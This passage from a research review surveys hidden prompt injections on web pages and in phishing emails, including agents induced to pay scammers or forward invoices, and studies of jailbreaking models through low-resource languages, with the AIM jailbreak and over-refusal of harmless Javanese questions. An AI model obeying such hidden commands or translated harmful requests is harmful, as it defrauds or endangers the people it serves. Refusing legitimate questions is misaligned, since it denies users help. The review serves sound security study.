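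Google found one page that uses a harsher deterrent. It draws AI readers to a second page that streams text endlessly, presumably to waste their time and computing power. Some authors only asked AI tools to add useful context to summaries for readers, which Google considers benign, though it notes that the same method could just as easily add false information or send readers to another site.

Hidden instructions meant to keep scrapers out reach both companies harvesting text for training and people who have asked an assistant to summarise one article. If a model obeyed one of the commands to delete files, the harm would fall on the owner of the computer it was running on, and a dislike of scrapers would not justify that. Khodayari and colleagues don't take either side, but argue for an enforceable, machine-readable way for site owners to state their wishes.

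### How long they had been there

To find out how old the instructions were, the researchers looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. An instruction already appeared in 93% of the copies from three months earlier, 77% of those from six months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier.

These percentages cover only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so they leave out any instruction that an owner had removed by then. They show that many of the instructions were old, but they don't measure what share of new ones will last. The browser check, however, found that about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared by January 2026, often because a listing had closed or a form had changed. Some may still have been there for other visitors, since a site can send different content to automated browsers, although the researchers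 rechecked pages by hand to reduce this problem.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions worked. They picked 100 distinct instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats: plain text extracted by a program that removed the markup, HTML source code including comments and styling, a snapshot describing the page as a browser rendered it, and the full server response including headers. People read the answers from all 5,200 runs to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

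| Format | Model obeyed | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

When given plain text, small models, with up to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), obeyed the hidden instructions 8% of the time, while the groups of larger models obeyed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time. Across all formats, models obeyed in 81 of the 5,200 runs.

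The researchers attribute the difference between formats to clues that converting a page to plain text removes. In HTML, a white sentence comes with its colour setting and a comment is enclosed in comment tags, so a model can distinguish both from the article.

The errors complicate this explanation, because many HTML and raw pages did not fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. A page's source code is often many times longer than its text. When a page did not fit, the model produced no usable answer and so could not follow the hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues warn against reading the low rates in those formats as resistance.

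Leaving out the failed runs, however, raises compliance only slightly, to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below 3.9%. Snapshots seldom caused errors, yet their compliance rate was also low. Errors therefore cannot explain most of the gap, though they were most common in small models, which also complied most often. Length could matter in another way, because a single sentence is a much smaller part of a long page of code than of a short text. The study did not separate this effect from that of the clues.

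It also does not report how many of the 100 instructions remained in each format. Plain text extracted from a page excludes the server headers and normally the metadata too. If some of the instructions were missing from the plain text, models followed more than 3.9% of those they received.

Models that noticed an injected instruction did not always resist it. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, pointed out the injection in 25% of their runs, while small models did so in under 5%. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

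These rates are far below the 78% and 86% that Torrielli's team got from ChatGPT and Gemini with white text in scientific papers. Torrielli's team wrote its instructions for a known task, whereas most people who hide instructions on websites leave one fixed sentence for any AI system that reads the page. The web test also covered only summaries, so it doesn't show what an agent with access to email or a bank card would have done after reading the same page. Khodayari and colleagues say that results on other tasks could be better or worse.

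### What a search for phrases misses

A phrase search checks text against a list of known phrases. It finds an English command to ignore previous instructions if the list contains that wording or a close variant. It can miss the same command in French, or in English spelled with tag characters, because each is a different string. An attacker can also encode the command or put it in an image.

Some instructions use ordinary English but none of the usual phrases. A hidden sentence that calls a shop the most trusted in the country could influence a summary without ordering the model to ignore anything. One of the study's main findings was that 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task, but the researchers had searched largely for phrases that do this, so they were unlikely to find many instructions of other kinds.

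Common Crawl's archive can miss instructions because its crawler does not log in to websites, and because an attacker could send the crawler a clean page and show the instruction only to a particular AI agent. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their count as a minimum for openly worded English instructions. The count does not measure how many disguised ones there are.

### Google's scan and Unit 42's catalogue

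For a report in April 2026, Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl. It also started with common phrases, and again most of the matches were educational. Google then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the page's subject, and people checked the results.

Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI out, and a small number of instructions meant to steal data or destroy files. One data-theft example was plainly an experiment. Google thought the destructive commands were unlikely to succeed and saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

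The malicious category in Google's data grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest, but it gives no totals, so the rise could mean a few dozen more cases or several thousand. It also does not say whether it counted sites or pages. If it counted pages, one large site could produce a rise of this size by changing its template. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, a single wording appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to two hosts.

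A month earlier, Unit 42 reported that attackers were "weaponizing" the technique. Its data came from its company's monitoring of web traffic rather than a public archive. The most common aim it recorded was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting an AI moderator to approve forbidden content (9.5%). It also described sites that tried to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal.

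The two reports differ more in how they graded their findings than in the findings themselves. Unit 42 ranks a case by what its author wanted and how bad the result would be, so it rates a one-line command to delete a database as critical, whether or not any model would carry it out. Google assessed how skilled the attempts were and whether they were likely to work. Google's approach is more useful for judging the present danger, while Unit 42's helps a company decide which powers to withhold from an agent.

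Unit 42 found that 37.8% of the prompts it recorded were in plain view, often in a footer, while the confirmed visible share in Khodayari and colleagues' academic collection was under 2%. Part of the reason is that half of that collection is server headers, which are not among Unit 42's leading methods. But even without the headers, only about 3% were visible on the page, so the two teams must have been looking at different kinds of site.

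Unit 42's best-known case is a page it reported in December 2025, which advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it, using hidden styling, invisible characters and commands repeated in several languages. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad checker in actual use, although it calls this one the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad review in a heading. It also reports no test of whether a model would obey the instructions.

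### Hiring, from both sides

Some of the instructions on public websites were meant for recruiters' software. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions on 40 pages that each promoted a job candidate. One told the screening model to give its author ten out of ten in every category and to take five points off everyone else. Unit 42 describes a personal website with transparent, off-screen text that called the site's owner extremely qualified and turned other AI visitors away.

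Forty-eight is far fewer than the roughly 140 résumés with hidden instructions that Zhang and colleagues found at one recruitment company, but applicants send most résumés privately, where a web crawler cannot reach them. Neither web report included a test of whether screening software had obeyed the instructions.

Employers have used the method against applicants. One job advertisement told any AI writing an application to open with a phrase that would reveal it, and asked human readers to ignore the instruction. This would catch an applicant who pastes the advertisement into a chatbot and submits the result unread. It might also catch one who only asked for help with their English, which some companies may not mind.

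### Fake sites that ask agents for money

In mid-2026 the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns in which criminals had built websites partly for AI agents to read. Its report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes the first as a scam aimed at programmers. The site was disguised as documentation for a piece of Python software and used popular search terms to rank higher in search results. Off-screen text and structured data told an agent that it could fix an error only by buying a licence key for $3, and gave it a payment link. The site could also accept payment of about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and would then display a fake key.

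Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, then tested it on the site with 26 models, using no real money. The agent paid when running on four of them: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. This is better evidence of danger than a summary test because the agent took an action that would have cost its owner money.

Zscaler did not report a trial with the hidden text removed, so its results do not show that the hidden text caused the payments. The page also visibly asked readers to pay for a key, and an agent might have paid because of the visible text alone. In that case the fraud would still have succeeded, but the hidden text would not have contributed to it.

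The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Hidden text near the bottom stated that the false address was the official one and told models to rank it first. Zscaler asked the same number of models which addresses they trusted. None was fooled when they also had the real DeBank site to compare. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the models had other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when they had only the fake. The visible page and its metadata were also forged, so here too the hidden text may not have been what fooled the models.

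It is unclear whether anyone paid. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects that the payments came from earlier frauds. Zscaler's director of security research, Amit Banker, told SC Media that the low price may have been deliberate, to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Victims could also have paid by card, and those payments would not appear in the wallet.

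Zscaler nevertheless describes its test results as "measurable real-world impact". *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, goes further, stating in a machine-written summary that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's own report documents two sets of malicious websites and some models that followed the sites' instructions in a sandbox, but no financial losses.

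An attacker who appears in two reports can also be counted twice. Zscaler traced the Python site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar website. One of those websites is the running-shoe page in Unit 42's catalogue. Because two companies found the page independently, its existence is more certain, but their reports are not evidence of two campaigns.

### Hidden text in email

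Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported in July 2025 that the email security company had found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. Such prompts are hard to find because so much hidden text in email has another purpose. When Microsoft began looking for prompts written in tag characters, the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales set off its first rule. After an adjustment, the rule mostly caught phishing messages with split words. Matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026, but a wave of prompt injection was not the cause.

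Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden text. The text was harmless filler meant to make the emails look normal to a scanner. An AI scanner might read it, but it gave no instructions, so these emails were not prompt injection in the usual sense.

Companies' vocabulary adds to the confusion. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an injection "direct" if the email tries to make an agent do something, such as forward a message, and "indirect" if it tries to sway a security tool's verdict. Most researchers would call both indirect. Sublime Security even counts hidden text copied from an ordinary newsletter as injection.

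Injections aimed at security tools are still worth distinguishing from those aimed at AI assistants. Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the injection Sublime had been seeing was meant to get a harmless verdict from security tools. An early example was a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025, described in SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. Until the autumn of 2026, then, Sublime, one of the companies looking hardest for prompt injection in email, had seen few messages that tried to instruct someone's AI assistant.

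*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a message that Barracuda described in October. The message looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector address. It gave the recipient a locked attachment and the password, and it also contained a hidden instruction for the recipient's AI assistant. That instruction could make the assistant present the email as genuine or urgent in its summary, so an employee who had overlooked the message might go back and open the email.

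Barracuda did not say how many such emails it had found, and Mascellino does not mention any assistant that was fooled. Barracuda's other examples include a résumé containing a request for a score of ten out of ten, and an invoice with a hidden request that the summary include a false task to change a supplier's payment details. The invoice is more worrying because an employee who is wary of a stranger's email may still trust a to-do list from their employer's software.

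### The October invoices

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security saw an email fraud that gave an order to the agent itself. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, reports that the emails went mostly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. They appeared to come from the company's chief executive or a co-founder and included an invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity firm. A fake chain of earlier replies and a discount about to expire added pressure.

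The same emails contained an instruction written in tag characters. The element that held it had white, one-pixel type and no width or height, and was marked so that screen readers would skip it. Tag characters are normally invisible, but some programs draw boxes for characters they cannot display, and the styling would conceal those boxes. The tag characters hide the instruction from a filter that looks for suspicious English.

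They also have a drawback for the attacker, because models in Graves's experiment almost never followed such text without a hint or a tool. An attacker who uses both layers gives up some possible victims for a better chance of getting past the filter.

The instruction was for the agent to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an address for accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, at the victim's own company. Nothing would leave the company, so a safeguard against leaks to outsiders might not be triggered. An invoice forwarded from the controller's mailbox could also look as if the controller had already seen it.

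Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some identified the injection and advised reporting the email. Trent does not report that any of them forwarded it or that any company lost money. His article then describes a hypothetical case in which an agent does forward it, which is a reasonable warning about agents able to do so.

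The security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) that prompt injection of all kinds had only a handful of confirmed victims. Darktrace sells protection, so it has little reason to understate the number. But a case is hard to confirm when the visible part of the email is itself a competent fraud. If a controller paid the $88,000, investigators would find a convincing invoice and a person who believed it, and they might never look for hidden instructions.

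## How much weaker refusals are in low-resource languages

A harmful request in Zulu is in plain view, unlike the hidden instruction in the October invoices, so the risk depends on how often the model refuses it. Studies since 2023 have compared refusals across languages, and their results range from no clear difference to an almost total failure to refuse in some languages. The studies tested different models and counted different things as failures.

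### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate AdvBench's 520 harmful requests into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 without any jailbreak wording, translated the answers back into English, and judged whether GPT-4 had engaged with the request, refused it or given an unclear answer.

The researchers' best-known figure is a 79% success rate in low-resource languages, against less than 1% in English. They tried each request in four low-resource languages and counted a success if any of the four worked, so the rate for each language alone was lower. The table gives separate percentages for those four and for some of the others.

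| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53 | 17 | 30 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43 | 45 | 12 |
| Hmong | 29 | 5 | 67 |
| Guarani | 16 | 18 | 66 |
| Bengali | 13 | 81 | 6 |
| Thai | 10 | 86 | 4 |
| Hindi | 7 | 92 | 2 |
| Italian | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| English | 1 | 99 | 0 |

The average for the first four languages is 35%. Having four tries makes a large difference. If the results in the four languages were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

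1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) ≈ 84%,

which is close to the 79% that the researchers found. Their combined figure therefore describes a persistent attacker who tries several languages. For somebody who asks once in Zulu, the relevant figure is 53%.

There is still a gap between languages. Combined in the same way, four mid-resource languages reached 22% and four high-resource languages reached 11%. None of the eight exceeded 15% alone.

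GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, but many of its other answers were unclear. It often just named the language, translated the request into English or repeated phrases until the answer made no sense. Sometimes it misread a request, for example by taking a computer script for the script of a play. Counting every answer except a refusal as a success, as some later studies do, would have raised the reported success rate for Hmong from 29% to 95%.

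Even the successful answers tended to be less detailed than those from AIM, an English jailbreak prompt then popular online. AIM worked 56% of the time, slightly more often than Zulu prompts. The tests used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the percentages are out of date.

### Asking by accident and asking on purpose

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes users who ask in their own language from those who choose a language to avoid a refusal. In one of its examples, ChatGPT refused a question about self-harm in English and Chinese but gave unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

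Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages. The researchers sent the translated requests unchanged to represent accidental users, and added the AIM prompt in English to represent deliberate ones. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, with three languages in each of the last three columns.

| Model and test | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
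|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, request alone | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4, request alone | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| ChatGPT, with AIM | 72.1 | 81.9 | 81.5 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 28.3 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 44.8 |

Without a jailbreak prompt, unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. With the AIM jailbreak prompt, ChatGPT gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. AIM already got past most of ChatGPT's refusals in English, so switching languages could add little.

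The label "accidental" can be misleading, because most of the requests came from a collection of deliberate attempts to provoke a model. The 10% for GPT-4 is therefore a rate for harmful requests and does not measure how often people get unsafe answers in everyday use.

Deng and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 as Yong and colleagues, but their low-resource average was 10%, compared with 35% for Yong's team. The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference. The teams' results differ by less than six points in the five non-English languages they both tested, and both found about 13% for Bengali. But Deng's team classed Bengali as low-resource, along with Swahili and Javanese. Yong's team put Bengali in its middle group, and its low-resource languages were Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. Bengali has about 285 million native speakers, so a result for Bengali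 is weak evidence about Guarani.

### Open models in 2026

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 50 studies, concludes that safety training in English still does not carry over reliably to other languages. It gives no average for the gap, so estimates for newer models have to come from individual experiments. It also repeats the 79% figure without mentioning that the figure combines four languages.

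*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by the amount of training text available. The attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was about 8% in the top tier, which includes English, Spanish and Chinese. It approached 80% in the bottom tier, which consists of Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. In the bottom tier, attack success averaged about 55% against Qwen2.5 7B and about 35% against Aya Expanse 8B.

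The researchers describe a sharp drop in refusals between the second and third tiers, but languages within a tier could differ greatly. In the third tier, Llama's rate for Hindi was 15%, while Qwen's rate for Swahili was 96%. Mixing languages or changing the script also changed the rates, sometimes increasing refusals.

Other tests of similar models give lower figures. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), average attack success in lower-resource languages ranged from 1.2% to 37.2% among open models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 18%, less than a quarter of its bottom-tier rate in *Minionese*. Differences in the languages, requests and scoring could all contribute to the gap. Ifebi and colleagues counted an answer as a success whenever WildGuard, a model that classifies answers, did not label it a refusal. GPT-4's unclear answers in Hmong would have counted as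 successes under that rule.

### Why one model failed in Swahili

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 8B with the requests from Deng's team before retraining it. The attack success rate was 95% in Swahili and between 10% and 22% in Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali and Javanese.

Swahili alone accounts for most of the apparent difference between English and the other languages. The model's average for all ten languages, including English and Chinese, was 21.7%. Without Swahili, the average falls to 13.5%, almost the same as the 13.7% for English. Apart from Swahili, only Bengali (22%) and Javanese (20%) were clearly worse than English.

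Swahili did much worse than Javanese, although both are low-resource languages, so a shortage of training text cannot be the only reason. The scoring method may be another. Qin and colleagues counted an answer as a successful attack if it was unsafe, but also if it was invalid, meaning irrelevant or not in natural sentences. For Swahili, they report unsafe and invalid answers separately only for retrained versions of the model. In one of these, the attack success rate was still 64%, but invalid answers made up 57 of those 64 points and unsafe answers fewer than seven.

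The untreated model's split may have been different, but the model was plainly weak in Swahili. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it got 43% of the questions right in Swahili and 63% in Bengali, and on school mathematics problems it got 31% and 68%. In one printed example, it mistook a question about sexual exploitation for one about wedding payments, then repeated a Swahili phrase over and over. The researchers label its reasoning unsafe, but the model had misunderstood the question and could not write a usable answer.

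The same problem may affect the 96% that Ifebi's team reported for Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili. Qin's team got 99% from that model. Ifebi's team tried to exclude incoherent answers, but their filter checked only the language, the characters and the length. A Swahili phrase repeated over and over could pass all three.

Invalid answers do not explain every high rate. According to Qin and colleagues, only the Qwen models in Swahili gave large numbers of them. Llama 3 8B also had a high rate in Swahili, 70%, but most of its failures were unsafe answers.

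### Twelve South Asian languages

The highest figures published in 2026 come from a test that mostly used harmless tasks. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested twelve models in twelve South Asian languages, including Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. When the models could answer in ordinary prose, the "jailbreak success" rate was at least 93% for every model and above 99% for most.

Most of the 45,216 prompts were harmless Wikipedia passages surrounded by instructions typical of jailbreaks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. A model "failed" if it did the task instead of refusing. This test shows whether suspicious wording triggers a refusal, but a model that summarises an encyclopedia article despite such wording has not given dangerous help.

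A smaller part of the benchmark used plainly harmful requests about chemical hazards, biological hazards and illicit access. When these were written in ordinary prose, the share that models failed to refuse ranged from 12% for GPT-4o to 21% for Llama 3.3 70B. Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, failed to refuse 18%, so its specialisation brought no obvious advantage.

These figures are more relevant, but they rest on only 60 requests per model, five in each language, so one answer changes a language's rate by 20 percentage points. The results table has no English column, so it cannot show how much weaker the refusals were than in English.

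Failing to refuse also did not necessarily mean giving harmful help. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri searched the answers for a list of unsafe words and for a marker they had placed in each harmful request. For eight of the twelve models, they found neither in any answer to these 60 requests. Some of those answers may have been evasive or off topic, like many of GPT-4's answers in Hmong, but some may still have been harmful, because a word list can miss harmful advice.

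### Agents that complete tasks

The evidence on larger, more recent models is different. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next. They gave the agents harmful tasks in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. Another model played a user who split each harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, using up to ten plans per task and ten messages per plan.

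The researchers measured how quickly an attack succeeded as well as whether it did. For each language they estimated the hazard, the chance that plan number s succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed:

h(s) = P(first success at plan s | no success before s).

The hazard ratio is the chance that a new plan succeeds in a given language, divided by the chance in English for the same task. A ratio of 1.5 means that each new plan is about one and a half times as likely to succeed as in English, and a ratio below 1 means that the agent is harder to misuse in that language.

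Of the 18 comparisons with English, 13 showed no clear difference. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English. For Urdu, the 95% confidence interval for the risk relative to English was 1.18 to 2.08. Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language, but its intervals were wide. Its interval for Hindi was 0.98 to 1.95, so the real risk could be about the same as in English or nearly double.

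Chance alone would produce about one clear difference in 18 comparisons, so some of the five found are probably real. But the differences don't follow the amount of training text in each language. French has plenty, and Telugu has the least or nearly the least of these seven languages.

One possible explanation is that the agents were too clumsy in Telugu to finish a harmful task. Talokar and colleagues tested this with harmless tasks and found similar scores in all seven languages. Qwen3-Next, for example, scored 79% in English and 76% in Telugu. Yet after reading the conversations, they attributed Qwen's lower misuse rates in Hindi and Telugu mainly to mistakes in using tools. Each harmless task was a single request, so the test may have missed mistakes that build up over a long conversation.

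Single harmful requests showed no consistent rise outside English either, so the long conversations don't fully explain the small differences. Weak refusals in English may explain them better. On single requests in English, GPT-5.1 completed 24% of the harmful task steps on average and Gemini 3 Flash completed 46%. Deng's tests with AIM also showed that switching languages adds less when a model already complies often in English.

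The choice of languages also limits the comparison. Urdu and Telugu have tens of millions of speakers and far more written text than Guarani or Hmong. The results are good evidence that a strong agent isn't necessarily easier to misuse in a language with less training text, but they don't show that GPT-5.1 would refuse as reliably in Yoruba. Both companies have also released newer models since.

### Translation and judging

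Most of these studies translate twice, first the request and then the answer. If the first translation is wrong, the model may receive a harmless or meaningless question, and its failure to refuse then doesn't show a weakness in its safety training. Deng's team reduced this risk by employing native speakers and having others check a sample. Yong's and Ifebi's teams relied on Google Translate, which is likely to be least accurate in low-resource languages. Ifebi's team also found that repeated machine translation could change a model's rate considerably, even though the translations were supposed to preserve the request's meaning.

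The second translation affects the judging, because a person or a model usually reads the answer in English. Translation may make a clumsy refusal hard to recognize or turn broken Swahili into tidier English. Qin and colleagues had five people check a sample of answers from their retrained models. The checkers agreed with the automatic judge, GPT-4o, more than 97% of the time, but they too read English translations. As the researchers acknowledge, this agreement does not validate the judgments in the original languages.

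Judges can also disagree about the same answers. On a second set of 500 requests, Qwen3 8B's average rate before retraining was 22% according to GPT-4o, 20% according to GLM-5.2 and 17% according to GPT-5.5. A five-point difference between two studies may therefore come only from the choice of judge. Across 280,000 answers from various models and versions, all three judges agreed on 85%.

Incoherent answers don't fit neatly into either the safe or the unsafe category. Counting them as unsafe exaggerates the danger, as it did for Qwen3 8B, because nonsense is harmless. But if they count as safe, a model that just writes badly will look well protected, and its next version might write well enough to do damage. Yong and colleagues reported unclear answers separately, which lets readers see both problems.

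Even a perfect translation of an English test such as AdvBench covers only the harms its writers had in mind. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. A translated English test would be unlikely to include a question about those products. Slurs and political threats also differ between places. The published rates may be too low in this respect, because a model could refuse every translated request and still give dangerous advice about a local poison.

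Benchmarks with locally written questions are becoming more common, especially for South and Southeast Asia, but the review found few for African languages. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, examined 207 AI safety studies and found that only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

There are so few studies that a single result can have a large influence. Lucas and colleagues report that GPT-4's rate of harmful answers rises from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, but both figures come from one 2024 study by Shen and colleagues. Lucas and colleagues give that study's figure for Javanese as 34%, while Deng and colleagues had found 11% for GPT-4 in the same language.

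### Harmless questions refused

A model that refused everything in Javanese would get a perfect score on harmful requests but be useless to Javanese speakers. Lucas and colleagues argue that people who use low-resource languages can get both too little protection from harmful answers and too many refusals of reasonable questions. In their example, a student who asks in Javanese about the 1965–66 mass killings in Indonesia gets a refusal, while an English speaker gets a proper answer.

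The example shows what could go wrong, but it is weak evidence about current models. The introduction to their paper attributes such behaviour to GPT-5 but cites the 2024 study, and a later passage attributes the same behaviour to GPT-4.

Measured rates of this second failure vary with the test. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages. They also refused fewer harmful requests as the amount of training text fell, so they had become worse at refusing the right requests rather than more or less willing to refuse in general.

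In *IndicJR*, how often models refused harmless tasks depended heavily on the answer format. When models had to fill in a form that offered refusal as an option, GPT-4o refused 65% of these tasks and Llama 3.3 70B refused 92%. When they could answer in ordinary prose, neither refused any. A company that puts a model behind such a form could therefore turn away many legitimate users, even if the same model serves them well as a chatbot.

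Those harmless tasks used encyclopedia passages, which give a model little reason to refuse. Questions about religious practice, a banned political party or a massacre are harder, because they share vocabulary with requests that a model should refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a more demanding test that measures refusals in each language on harmless requests that differ only slightly from harmful ones. Such pairs can show whether a model responds to the harm in a request or only to certain words. But somebody who knows Indonesian history would have to write the pair for the Javanese student's question.

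## Why safety training transfers poorly between languages

The usual explanation for weak refusals in a language like Javanese is that most of the examples that teach a model to refuse are in English and a few other languages, while the model learns to understand many more languages from ordinary text. Whether it refuses depends on internal features it learned from the safety examples, and a Javanese request may not activate them even if the model understands it. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between an understanding that is largely independent of language and safety training that favours the dominant languages.

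The least supported step in this argument is the claim that the model understands the request, which holds much better for some languages than for others.

### Safety examples in a few languages

Companies rarely publish the mix of languages in their training data, so outsiders mostly have to infer that the safety examples are in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* uses each language's share of the Common Crawl web archive as a rough measure of how much text in that language a model was trained on, but this does not cover safety examples. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) state in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that open models with seven or eight billion parameters get no specific safety training in African languages.

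Yang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by choosing the training languages. They gave two open models extra safety training in only English, Chinese and Korean, using six standard methods, and then tested the models in ten languages. With Qwen2.5 7B, every method cut attack success to 4% or less in the three training languages. In Swahili, attack success was 56% before the extra training and between 44% and 57% after it, depending on the method.

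The language of the training examples clearly matters, but it can't fully explain how well safety training transfers. The training contained no Bengali either, yet attack success in Bengali fell from 27% to between 11% and 19%. For Llama 3.1 8B, attack success in Swahili also fell somewhat, from 46% to between 19% and 38%. An obvious candidate for the other factor is the model's proficiency in the language being transferred to.

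### How much the models understand

Yang and colleagues compared the numbers that each layer of a language model produces for the same requests in different languages. In the first and last layers, requests grouped mainly by language, but in the middle layers, translations of the same request produced similar numbers. In seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this grouping by meaning was clearest between 44% and 68% of the way through the layers.

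That is good evidence that a model can represent meaning in a form that several languages share. But the study's ten languages did not include Yoruba, Zulu or Hausa, and other evidence about such languages is less encouraging. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* reports scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options, where guessing would get about 25%. In Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, Qwen2.5 7B scored between 26% and 28%, Gemma 2 9B between 23% and 29%, and Llama 3.1 8B between 25% and 35%. Answering an exam question takes more than understanding a one-line request, so these models may still understand such a request, but their scores don't show that they do.

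Native speakers who read the answers in Oppong and colleagues' study found that models understood some harmful requests but not others. Mistral answered one in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had evidently understood it. In many other answers, the model misread or repeated the question. One model put Bible verses into its Twi answers, while Qwen2.5 drifted into French, Wolof or Yoruba when the question was in Twi. In these cases, the model's poor command of the language is a more basic problem than its safety training.

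### What a direction is

To find out whether a model detects the harm in a request, researchers look for a direction in its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Each list usually has thousands of numbers. If it had only two, each request would be a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction would be an arrow across the sheet. Researchers look for an arrow along which harmful requests lie further than harmless ones.

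The standard method is to run many harmful and many harmless requests through the model and average the activations of each group. With μ for an average, the direction v is the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one, scaled to a length of 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A new request with activations h then gets a score, which is its projection onto the arrow:

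s = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

Suppose that harmless English requests average (1, 1), harmful ones average (4, 5), and the model refuses when the score is above 4. The arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the results for six requests, and all its numbers are invented.

| Request | Activations | Score | Model refuses |
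|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (4, 5) | 6.4 | Yes |
| Harmless, English | (1, 1) | 1.4 | No |
| Harmful, Swahili | (3, 2) | 3.4 | No |
| Harmless, Swahili | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 | No |
| Harmful, Zulu | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | No |
| Harmless, Zulu | (0.2, 1.1) | 1.0 | No |

The model answers the harmful request in Swahili because the score, although it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, is too low to cause a refusal. It also answers the request in Zulu, where the score contains no information about harm.

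Researchers can also change the activations while the model is running, which shows whether a direction affects the model's behaviour or is only correlated with it. Adding one unit of v raises the harmful Swahili request from 3.4 to 4.4, and the model refuses it. Adding enough of v to make the model refuse the harmful Zulu request would make it refuse the harmless one too.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

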